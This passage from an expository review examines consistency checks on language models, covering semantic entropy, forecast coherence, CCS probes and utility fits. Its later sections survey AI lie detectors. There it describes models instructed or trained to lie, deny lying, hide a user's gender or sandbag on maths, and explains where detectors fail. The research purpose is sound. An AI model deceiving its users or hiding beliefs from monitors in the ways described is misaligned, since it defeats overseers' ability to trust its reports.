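On the repeated errors, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because entropy is zero when all 15 samples agree, and no correct answer can have lower entropy. Probes on the model's activations are more informative because they don't depend on the samples agreeing. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested these probes on the same set of questions,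 the probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on the repeated errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on the others. The activations therefore often contain some sign that a repeated answer is wrong.

Asking a second model helps if the two models make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error on a question, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error only 9.6% of the time. Ding found much more overlap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions that both got wrong. Their preferences for particular answer letters predicted a match on only 38% of them. The two results are compatible because Ding's figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and a multiple-choice question has few wrong answers.

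Models sometimes make the same error because they share a convention. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimous and wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA problems. On one of those problems, all four gave an energy of 1900 kJ/mol, while the answer key had 11.44 kJ/g, the same quantity in another unit.

### When every sample reads the same text

Sampling answers separately prevents a model from fitting one answer to another, but it can still fit all of them to the prompt. If the prompt contains a false statement, the answers can agree because they all follow that statement. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) gave three models from three companies the same documents, all of them tampered with. The models' agreement score was 0.96, and they were wrong 99% of the time.

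The shared text can include the model's own earlier mistakes. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for claims that came straight after another false claim than for the first in a run. A plausible reason is that the first false claim narrows what can follow, so the samples agree on a continuation that fits it. Follow-on claims outnumbered first ones by nearly four to one, so semantic entropy gave a weaker signal for most of the false claims. To avoid this, a tester can ask about each claim in a new conversation that leaves out the earlier ones.

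Asking the same thing repeatedly can also make a model look more settled than it is. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) interrupted models while they were reasoning about a problem and asked for an answer each time. In an early run with a small reasoning model, two annotators examined all 134 cases where the interrupted answers agreed with one another and were wrong. The model had settled on the answer in only 24.6% of these cases. In 56.7% it hadn't yet reached an answer and gave a placeholder, and in the remaining 18.7% the answer came from the format of the request. Rewording the request exposed many of the placeholders. Two differently worded requests produced the same answer only 45% of the time early in the reasoning, compared with 87% near the end.

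### Probabilities that should add up

Logical checks test whether a model's answers to different questions obey a rule that links them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such rules to test forecasts of real events, putting each question to the model separately. The table gives four of the rules and the share of cases in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini broke each one.

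| Rule | What the forecasts should satisfy | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

To decide what counts as a violation, Paleka and colleagues calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the forecasts. For the negation rule, the guaranteed profit is

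V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

where p is the forecast for the event and q the forecast that it won't happen. If q = 1 − p, the two square roots add up to 1 and the profit is zero. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, which was the threshold for a violation.

o1-mini broke the paraphrase rule about as often as the negation rule. Many of its failures may therefore reflect general variation between one answer and the next, and not any particular trouble with opposites.

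On some rules, models that were more consistent were also more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Across the models they tested, violations of the conditional rule correlated with worse Brier scores at 0.92 on the prediction-market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Stronger models tend to be better at both forecasting and logic, which explains some of the correlation.

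The researchers built a forecaster that answers related questions and adjusts its answers until the trader can no longer profit from inconsistencies between them. It broke the rules used for the adjustment less often, but it didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. A model can also pass the negation and paraphrase checks with no information, by answering 50% to every question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives a similar example for questions with three possible labels, where a system that gives every label a probability of 1/3 and every negated label 2/3 passes all the study's tests.

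Some newer models do much better. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B).

Two of the models were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average, while three had persistent incoherence that varied from item to item. In every model, large deviations from the law indicated inaccurate answers. If a model satisfies this law across many unrelated items without seeing its other answers, and its answers are accurate, that is good evidence that its dispositions are consistent with one another.

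Other results suggest that the fit can be fragile. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts about stock returns, and found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it about tenfold. A model that consulted one stored probability for each event wouldn't be so sensitive to such details.

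The layout of a test can also make forecasts look coherent. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did extremely well on two consistency measures that compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible outcomes of a single event, such as the teams that could win a league. If a model writes all these probabilities in one reply, it can read the earlier ones as it writes the later ones. High scores would then show that it can keep a list consistent, which doesn't require stable forecasts. When a program queries the model about each event separately, nothing ensures that the forecasts are consistent, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes incoherence in that setting as the norm.

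### True plus false

In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) tested the negation rule in a simulation of people influencing one another's opinions. A language model plays each person. It receives a claim, the person's current probability for it and the neighbours' probabilities, and returns an updated probability.

The researchers then gave the model the same situation in reverse, replacing the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p. For example, someone who is 70% sure that a token is red, and whose neighbours are 80% and 60% sure, becomes someone who is 30% sure that it is blue, and whose neighbours are 20% and 40% sure. Both versions contain the same information, so the model's two answers should add up to 1.

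Qwen3-4B's replies added up to 1.18 on average, instead of 1, across 2,304 situations from the simulation, so the model overestimated the probability of whichever claim it saw by about 9 percentage points. This resembles the bias towards answering yes that other researchers found by reversing comparison questions.

A second experiment addressed two other possible explanations. It used 24 invented situations with exactly two outcomes each, and added small Llama and Gemma models. Replacing a claim with its opposite caused a discrepancy two to ten times as large as replacing it with a paraphrase, which counts against the explanation that any change of wording shifts the answer. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the reversal also changes all the numbers in the prompt.

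The other possibility was that the models had trouble with the word "not", as some models do. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that base models were right 53% to 64% of the time on negated prompts and 89% to 97% of the time on positive ones. Imel and Qi avoided this problem in their main test by stating both outcomes positively, as in "the token is red" and "the token is blue".

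Random sampling can also keep the two answers from adding up to 1. Suppose a model answers 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability to each version of a claim. Its average answers are both 0.5, which add up to 1, but a single pair of answers misses that total by 0.3 on average. Imel and Qi therefore also sampled repeatedly, and the discrepancy persisted. These three small models do have a stable disposition, but part of it is a tendency to favour whichever claim they are shown, so we can't read the reported number as a belief that is independent of the wording.

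Imel and Qi also tried a repair that averages each answer with 1 minus the answer to the opposite claim. Answers of 0.7 for red and 0.5 for blue become 0.6 and 0.4. The repaired numbers always add up to 1, whatever the model answered. They were more accurate than the average of the two original wordings, but by the final round of the simulation they beat the better wording for only one of the three models. Someone who saw only the repaired numbers would find them perfectly coherent, even though the averaging made them so after the model had answered.

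### Looking for beliefs in the activations

Researchers have also used consistency to search for beliefs inside a model. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find knowledge stored in a model even when the model's output is false. The method uses no labels showing which answers are correct.

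CCS starts with a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the model's activations for each. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word itself is less prominent. Finally, it trains a probe that turns the activations into a probability that each text is true. Call these probabilities p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

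loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is zero when the probe assigns a probability of 0 to at least one of the texts. Without the second term, a probe that assigned 0.5 to every text would have a loss of 0 instead of 0.25.

Across ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most of the models were hardly affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations evidently still contained information about the right answers when its output had become less reliable, which is evidence for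 a disposition that survives a change in the prompt.

Burns and colleagues argued for CCS on the grounds that truth is consistent in a way that few other features of a model's activations are likely to be. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the CCS loss doesn't distinguish truth from any other yes/no feature.

The proof takes one line. Let h be any feature of a question that is either 1 or 0. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text the value h and the "No" text the value 1 − h. The loss is then

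[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0² + 0² = 0.

The first term is zero because 1 − (1 − h) is h. The second is zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. For example, h could be 1 when the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are cats birds?" has 12 letters, so this probe would answer yes with complete confidence and still have zero loss. Perfect consistency therefore doesn't show that a probe has found what the model believes.

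The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. In practice, a CCS probe can use only what it can read from the activations, and few models are likely to represent prominently whether a question has an even number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which features the probes learn to detect.

In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, was given prompts about film reviews, each with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%). Many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead, some with 100% accuracy.

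In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes mostly predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. That prompt also said that everyone always copies Alice's answers, so the probes may have detected what the text made likely. Or they may have detected only whether the final word matched Alice's.

In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and always answering wrongly about companies, but it did not include her opinion on the question being asked. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers on companies, while the probes stayed fairly accurate on other topics.

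Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made much the same predictions as a standard method that finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. The consistency requirement may have contributed little to the original results.

One reply, which Burns made before the proof appeared, is that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the list would be short. To predict internet text, a model needs to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set can be as consistent as the truth.

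Another response is to reduce the influence of prominent features unrelated to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) does this by sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately.

Later tests suggest that the problem remains. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested CCS and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). When they added a character who agreed at random with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points from extra punctuation and less than 2 from a change of tense. Given statements by politicians and other public figures, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual correctness. Trying the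 cluster method on part of the test data didn't change the overall conclusions.

The same study mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. The methods' confidence scores were about as high for the opinions as for the maths. A probe's outputs can therefore be confident and consistent enough to look like a "belief" even when the question has no true answer.

### Do preferences fit on one scale?

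Claims that models have values also rely heavily on consistency. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, reports that language models have coherent value systems that are more than repeated biases from their training data. The researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a utility, meaning one number per outcome, that predicts each model's choices.

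Choices vary from sample to sample, so the method treats each utility as an average with some random variation around it. In this approach, known as a Thurstonian model, the probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B))).

μ and σ² are the average and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ uses the normal curve to convert the gap between two averages into a probability. The model should choose A 50% of the time if the averages are equal, and 84% of the time if A's average exceeds B's by the square root in the formula.

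The model makes each choice in a separate request. If one set of numbers predicts choices that weren't used to calculate it, that is evidence that the model has dispositions about the outcomes.

The usual procedure can hide large effects of option order. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the measurement with 136 to 168 outcomes per topic and a median of about 9,100 choices for each combination of model and topic. It presented each sampled pair in both orders, which prevents a habit of picking the first option from counting as a preference but also removes that habit from the result. Suppose a model prefers a new hospital to a new library 95% of the time when the hospital comes first, and 45% of the time when it comes second. The average of 70% looks like a moderate preference for the hospital, even though the model chooses the library 55% of the time when the library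 comes first. A good fit is therefore evidence of an average disposition, but it doesn't show that a user who asks once will get an answer that reflects it. The paper also reports a gap between the fitted utilities and how the models behave.

Wording can greatly affect how models answer moral dilemmas. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on the trolley problem (whether to pull a lever, killing one person to save several others) and a related dilemma. It repeated an earlier study's prompt 1,000 times per model and dilemma, then tried three other versions, one of which reversed the order. Changes in the prompt shifted the answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. Repeating one prompt 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of how a model tends to answer that prompt, but in these cases it provides very little evidence about a general moral view.

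Similar problems affect other tests of character. The review *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites work in which trivial changes, such as different option labels, changed models' answers more than 70% of the time. Personality tests produced different profiles depending on whether the options had letters or numbers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined whether the cultural values that surveys find in models come from the model or from the survey's design, and concluded that current surveys have significant limitations. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes, as a basic requirement, that a model should be equally likely to choose either of two labels for the same option. A model that always picks the first option fails this requirement even if its answers are consistent.

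Even when sampling noise averages out, a model's answers to different types of question may not fit one scale. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a user wanted and asked them to put prices on flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One question type asked for the most the user would pay for an item. Another showed two offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

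If the model relies on one set of values, its answers about the most the user would pay for each flight determine its answer about the price increase that would make the two equally good. Suppose it answers that the user would pay up to $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and up to $550 for flight B, which costs $350. The user would gain $100 from A and $200 from B, so B's price could rise by $100 before the two were equally good. The model should give the same figure when asked directly.

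Ford and colleagues found large, persistent disagreements in all three domains, particularly between the two types of question. They compared averages over repeated calls, so more sampling wouldn't remove the disagreements. These results are consistent with a stable disposition for each type of question, but they count against a single stored set of values behind both. The models estimated what someone else would pay, so the study didn't test whether the models' own preferences are any more coherent.

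## Can cross-questioning catch a lying model?

Cross-questioning can catch many of the lies a model tells when instructed to lie. But the best-known method did no better than chance on models that researchers had trained to hide something. That method doesn't look for contradictions, which are a weak sign of lying even in people. A liar who repeats a prepared story can be as consistent as someone telling the truth. With models, it is also hard to establish that the model "knew" the truth when it gave a false answer.

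### Liars repeat and honest people reconstruct

Both laypeople and professionals take inconsistency as a sign of lying, according to *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016), a review of research on groups of suspects. In 1999, the psychologists Granhag and Strömwall gave a reason to doubt this, the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. They proposed that a liar tries to repeat a prepared story, while an honest person tries to recall what happened, and memory rebuilds the event a little differently each time.

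Most changes in an honest account involve accurate details. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled an event twice, with different memory prompts each time. Details that appeared in both accounts were accurate 95% of the time, compared with 87% for details added the second time and 93% for those dropped. Contradictory details were accurate only 49% of the time, but there were few of them.

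In *Partners in Crime* (2003), Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson interrogated ten honest pairs and ten lying pairs about an alibi, questioning each person twice. Liars agreed with their partners more than truth tellers did, and their own accounts were as consistent over time as those of truth tellers. In *The devil is in the detail* (2019), Hudson, Vrij and colleagues also report that earlier research found truth tellers no more consistent than liars over several interviews. Yet when Strömwall and colleagues asked 120 students to judge such statements and explain their verdicts, the students most often cited consistency within pairs, which had little diagnostic value.

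A rehearsed alibi fixes the answers before anyone asks, so two liars who have agreed on one can pass a separate-context check. Their agreement is good evidence that they share a story, but it doesn't show that the story is true.

### Questions that liars haven't prepared for

An interviewer can make repetition harder by asking about something the liars didn't discuss. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) studied pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant, interviewing each person separately. The interviewers began with questions that liars would expect, then asked about the layout and the timing, and had each person draw the restaurant. Lying pairs agreed as well as honest pairs on the expected questions but less on the unexpected ones. The level of agreement on the unexpected questions was enough to classify up to 80% of participants correctly,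 and the drawings worked particularly well.

Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, designed an interview to make it hard for a single liar to repeat their answers. Twenty-four people committed a mock crime, while 24 others did harmless tasks. The guilty participants had to claim that they had done the harmless tasks, and could first ask an experimenter any questions about these tasks. Only 5 of their 215 questions concerned peripheral details. Everyone then answered very specific questions, such as what colour an office door was, as quickly as they could. A week later, the interviewers asked them the same questions again without warning.

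Innocent participants answered 89% of the questions the same way both times, and guilty participants 71%. A statistical rule based on consistency alone classified 69% of participants correctly, compared with 54% for the interviewers. When the researchers stopped counting repeated evasions, such as "I don't know", as consistent, the rule's accuracy rose to 94%. They fitted the rule to the same 48 people it classified, so it would probably do worse on new people.

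Liars repeated 76% of their answers to peripheral questions and only 67% of their answers about central details, even though the peripheral questions should have been the hardest to answer consistently. The gap between innocent and guilty participants was 1.41 standard deviations for central questions and 0.55 for peripheral ones. Masip and colleagues suggest that inventing an answer on the spot may have fixed it in the liar's memory. If so, something like retroactive coherence happens in people too, with an improvised answer becoming part of the story that later answers must fit.

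Researchers dispute how much such interviews help. A meta-analysis cited in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* found that people who judge truths and lies without any special technique are right about 54% of the time. A later meta-analysis by Vrij and others found 71% accuracy for interviews designed to make lying more demanding, including ones with unanticipated questions, and 56% for standard interviews. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* reports critics' objection that the 71% combines results from human judges, who were right 62% of the time, with results from statistical analyses of the transcripts, which were right 78% of the time.

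Some experiments found no benefit. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, liars planned to install a virus on a networked computer and truth tellers planned to install a presentation program. The two groups' answers didn't differ in detail or plausibility. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* cites simulations suggesting that a slight bias towards publishing positive results would produce much the same published evidence even if people couldn't detect lies from verbal or nonverbal cues at all.

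Waiting a week or demanding quick answers wouldn't do much to expose a lying language model, which can reread its story in the transcript. But a tester, unlike a detective, can fork the conversation and ask every question as if it were the first.

### Forty-eight questions after a suspected lie

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built a lie detector that relies on forking the conversation. They count a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly when asked in an ordinary way. After a suspected lie, they ask the model 48 yes/no questions, each in a separate copy of the conversation that ends with the suspected lie. The model can therefore see the lie but not its answers to the other questions.

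Of the 48 questions, 24 are about lying, for example "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?" Ten are factual, such as one asking whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 are ambiguous or meaningless. One of these asks the model to pick randomly between yes and no, and another is in an invented language.

A logistic regression then turns the answers into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈)))

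Here xᵢ is 1 if the model answered yes to question i and 0 if it answered no. Training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant b so that answers typical of lying models raise the probability. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained this classifier on 1,792 lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, which they prompted to lie or be honest. They then applied it unchanged to other lies and other models. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing lies from honest answers, where 0.5 is chance.

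| Source of the lies | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, on topics left out of the training | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned to lie (four versions) | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned to lie (four versions) | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned to lie (five versions) | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B, told to lie | 0.88 |
| Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.80 |
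| GPT-3.5, role-playing someone with a motive to lie | 0.76 |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

In the role-play scenarios, nobody told the model to lie. For example, it might play a pet shop salesperson who has to sell dogs from an unhealthy breed. The classifier transferred to these scenarios and to most of the other models, which surprised the researchers. It failed when the model was agreeing with a user's mistake, but its AUC in those cases rose from 0.42 to 0.74 when the researchers replaced each yes or no with the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. This change helped in nearly every experiment, apparently because a lie can shift the probabilities without changing the answer.

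A high AUC isn't enough for practical use, because the tester also has to choose a score above which an answer counts as a lie. Some of the experiments needed a different cut-off from the rest, and finding the right one requires examples already labelled as lies or honest answers.

### What the pattern of answers reveals

When Pacchiardi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?" after it had lied, it never admitted lying. When they asked follow-up questions, its answers stayed consistent with the lie in more than 80% of cases, so looking for contradictions would usually not have exposed the lie.

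The classifier relies on the fact that a model that has just lied tends to answer unrelated questions differently. It doesn't check whether the 48 answers contradict the suspected lie or one another. With log-probabilities as input, the ambiguous questions alone gave an AUC of 0.99 for lies about a single topic and 0.81 for lies in role-play, while the factual questions alone gave only 0.71 and 0.64. A meaningless question has no true answer for the model to contradict, and Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know why such questions work across different models.

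The score is a better indicator of what the model will do next than of what it has done. It correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with the probability that the model would lie in its later answers. The classifier can therefore raise a false alarm when a prompt tells the model to lie but the model hasn't yet done so, and it can miss a lie if the user has since told the model to be truthful. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answer with a wrong one, the score stayed low, so a false statement in the transcript isn't enough to trigger the classifier.

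In one comparison, the researchers followed a lie with one of two instructions that mean almost the same thing. The first told the model to forget the previous instruction and answer correctly, and the second told it to ignore that instruction and answer truthfully. The classifier's estimated probability of lying was 76% after the first and 17% after the second. The paper presents this as a successful prediction, but reports that the model then lied 1% of the time after the first instruction and 28% after the second. These rates are the reverse of what the classifier predicted, so the researchers probably swapped the labels on one pair of figures.

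Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the classifier identifies a latent intention or disposition to lie. "Disposition" seems the safer word, because in most of these experiments the transcript contained an instruction to lie or a motive for lying, and either could change how a model answers all sorts of questions. The researchers argue that the fine-tuned models rule out an effect of the prompt, since those models lied without instructions. But the transcript still marked the speaker as a liar, because the researchers elicited these lies by labelling the speaker "Assistant 2", a character that always lied in the fine-tuning data.

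The score also can't show that an intention to deceive came before the lie, because the model answers the 48 questions after reading the lie.

### One model examines another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, looked for contradictions to find factual errors rather than lies. One model makes a claim, and a second model, the examiner, writes questions about it. The first model answers them, and the examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before it declares the claim correct or incorrect. The same model can play both parts with different prompts.

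In their example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the model names Hymenaeus, and it later describes Hera as the goddess of marriage. The examiner concludes that the original claim was wrong.

Across several sets of factual questions, this method found more than 70% of the false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure of its claims exposed only 18% to 36% of the false ones. On a set of questions where ChatGPT was right 81% of the time, 190 out of 1,000 claims would be false. A method that found exactly 70% of these, and was right in 80% of its rejections, would reject 133 false claims and 33 true ones.

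The examined model can see its original claim throughout, so this is a same-context check. A model could pass it by defending its first answer, as GPT-4 did when it invented a factorisation, or by consistently repeating a false claim it had learned. The examiner may also know the right answer, in which case it detects some errors from its own knowledge and not from contradictions in the answers.

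Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a model's explanations in *Cross-Examiner*. Their program breaks a question and the model's explanation into simple statements, turns these into yes/no questions, and works out how the model should answer if it is being consistent. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for an auction while a Sikh guest hands out flyers, and the model is asked which guest is giving. It explains that the Jewish guest is giving items and the Sikh guest is giving information, then answers that it is the Sikh guest. One follow-up question is whether donating items is giving, and the model would have to say no to stay consistent with its choice.

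The researchers measured the quality of the follow-up questions, not how many lies or hidden biases they exposed. Human raters gave the top score to 45.0% of the questions from the best version of the program and to 38.3% of those a language model wrote unaided. These percentages represent about 18 of 40 and 23 of 60 questions, based on only 20 starting questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The program also failed to produce a usable question 30% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the unaided model. Villa and colleagues warn that consistency can't replace faithfulness, since a model can give a false account of its reasons and then stick to it.

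### Lie detectors on newer models

A more recent benchmark, Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), contains both lies that prompts ask for and lies that researchers trained into models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that Pacchiardi and colleagues' method and a common kind of activation probe were both close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. The MASK benchmark, also from 2025, puts models under pressure in the prompt to see whether they lie, so it mainly tests models rather than detectors.

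Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared four detectors:

- The unrelated-questions classifier follows Pacchiardi and colleagues, with 50 questions and the log-probabilities of yes and no.
- The Apollo probe reads activations from the suspect answer itself, without asking anything more.
- The did-you-lie probe reads activations at the point where the model answers yes or no to the question of whether it lied in its last message.
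- The chain-of-thought judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the suspect model's reasoning and reply.

They first told 31 open-weight models to lie in response to trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. Half of the prompts also included an instruction to maintain the lie when challenged. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging, but it applies only to lies that the models were instructed to tell.

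The researchers then trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something. One treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. The table compares these trained lies with lies that the models were prompted to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that the detector catches and the share of honest answers that it clears, so chance is 0.50.

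| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The questioning method matched or beat the probes on prompted lies but did worst on trained ones. The Apollo probe still usually scored trained lies higher than honest answers (AUC 0.75). Its balanced accuracy was near chance because the researchers had set its cut-off so that only 1% of ordinary replies would trigger it, and most of the trained lies evidently scored below it.

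To find out whether training caused the drop, the researchers put the secret about the user's gender in the original Qwen models' prompt instead. The unrelated questions and the Apollo probe did badly here too, so both seem to fail on this kind of lie however the model learns the secret. The did-you-lie probe reached 0.85 on these prompted models, so training probably caused its drop.

The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, far above the other three. But the researchers kept only lies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, which favours a judge that reads the reasoning. The judge would do worse on a model that hid its belief in its reasoning too.

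The did-you-lie probe is a form of questioning, but it doesn't depend on an honest answer. Its training data included models that lied and then confessed, as well as models that lied and then denied it, so it can learn to recognise a lie in the activations behind either reply. However, every lie in that data was about which country a famous city is in. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared the did-you-lie probe with new probes trained on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In that comparison, the new probes read the reply and the written reasoning without any follow-up question.

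Detection rates can also depend on small details of the analysis. The original study of the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies while raising a false alarm on 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the cut-off for flagging a reply as a lie. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

### Did the model know better when it answered?

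Researchers can test a lie detector only on answers they know to be lies, and they disagree about how to identify those answers. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) proposed asking a hard question and then an easier one that depends on the same fact. If the model gets the hard question wrong and the easier one right, they treat the right answer as its belief and the wrong answer as a departure from that belief.

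Their questions describe who can contact whom, in chains of up to 80 people. For example, Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice. Messages can pass along the chain, but only through the stated contacts, so Lucy can't reach Alice because nothing links Brandon to Anna. The easier question, asked in the same conversation, covers a shorter stretch of the chain that includes the missing link.

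Wu and colleagues calculated two scores. In their simplest form, these are

behaviour = P(wrong on the long question and right on the short one)

intention = log[P(right | chain complete) / P(right | chain broken)].

A positive intention score means the model tends to answer that a connection exists, and a negative score means it tends to answer that none does. The researchers also asked reversed questions, such as whether Lucy cannot contact Alice, to cancel out a preference for the word "yes".

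Both scores rose with the length of the chain in most of the 16 models that Wu and colleagues tested. Each model also leaned in a consistent direction. o3-mini tended to deny connections, while most others tended to invent them. Wu and colleagues argue that high scores on both measures are strong evidence of deception, but they accept that neither score proves it alone. A model could get a high behaviour score because the long question was too hard, and a high intention score doesn't show that the model knows its answer is false.

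A model that never says anything it knows to be false could score high on both intention and behaviour. Suppose it can follow short chains but loses track of long ones and then treats them as complete. It might be right about 90% of complete long chains, 40% of broken ones and 95% of the short follow-up questions (all three figures are invented). Its intention score would be ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.81. If its mistakes on the two questions were independent, its behaviour score would be 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57.

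Some of Wu and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. Weaker models began to contradict themselves on chains of five people and stronger ones on chains of 20, as we'd expect if difficulty caused the contradictions. When the researchers added a message saying the user had a strong intuition that a path existed, two models leaned further towards inventing connections, but their behaviour scores hardly changed.

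The test can also miss a lying model. The model's first answer is still in its context when it reads the second question, so it can give a second false answer to match. The behaviour score counts only cases where the second answer is right, so a model that always did this would score 0, the same as a model that answered everything correctly.

Shkolnikov objects that the second answer shows what the model favours after reading an easier question, not what it believed when it answered the harder one. This is the error of deferred commitment again. Shkolnikov also points out that the test doesn't show that the model would gain by misleading the user. The model's tendency to favour one answer could come from how the network represents complete and broken chains.

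Wu and colleagues' results still show that the model could use the crucial fact when the chain was short. When the chain was long, it failed to use that fact, even though the transcript again contained everything it needed, and its failures weren't random. This is useful to know about a model's reliability, whether or not the word "deception" applies.

To show that a model prefers a false answer because the answer misleads, researchers can change whether it could mislead anyone. Shkolnikov did this with a simulated trader who buys shares on an insider tip. The trader's manager, Amy, then asks whether the trader received non-public information before the announcement. In one version Amy already knows about the tip, so a denial can't fool her, and in the other she doesn't.

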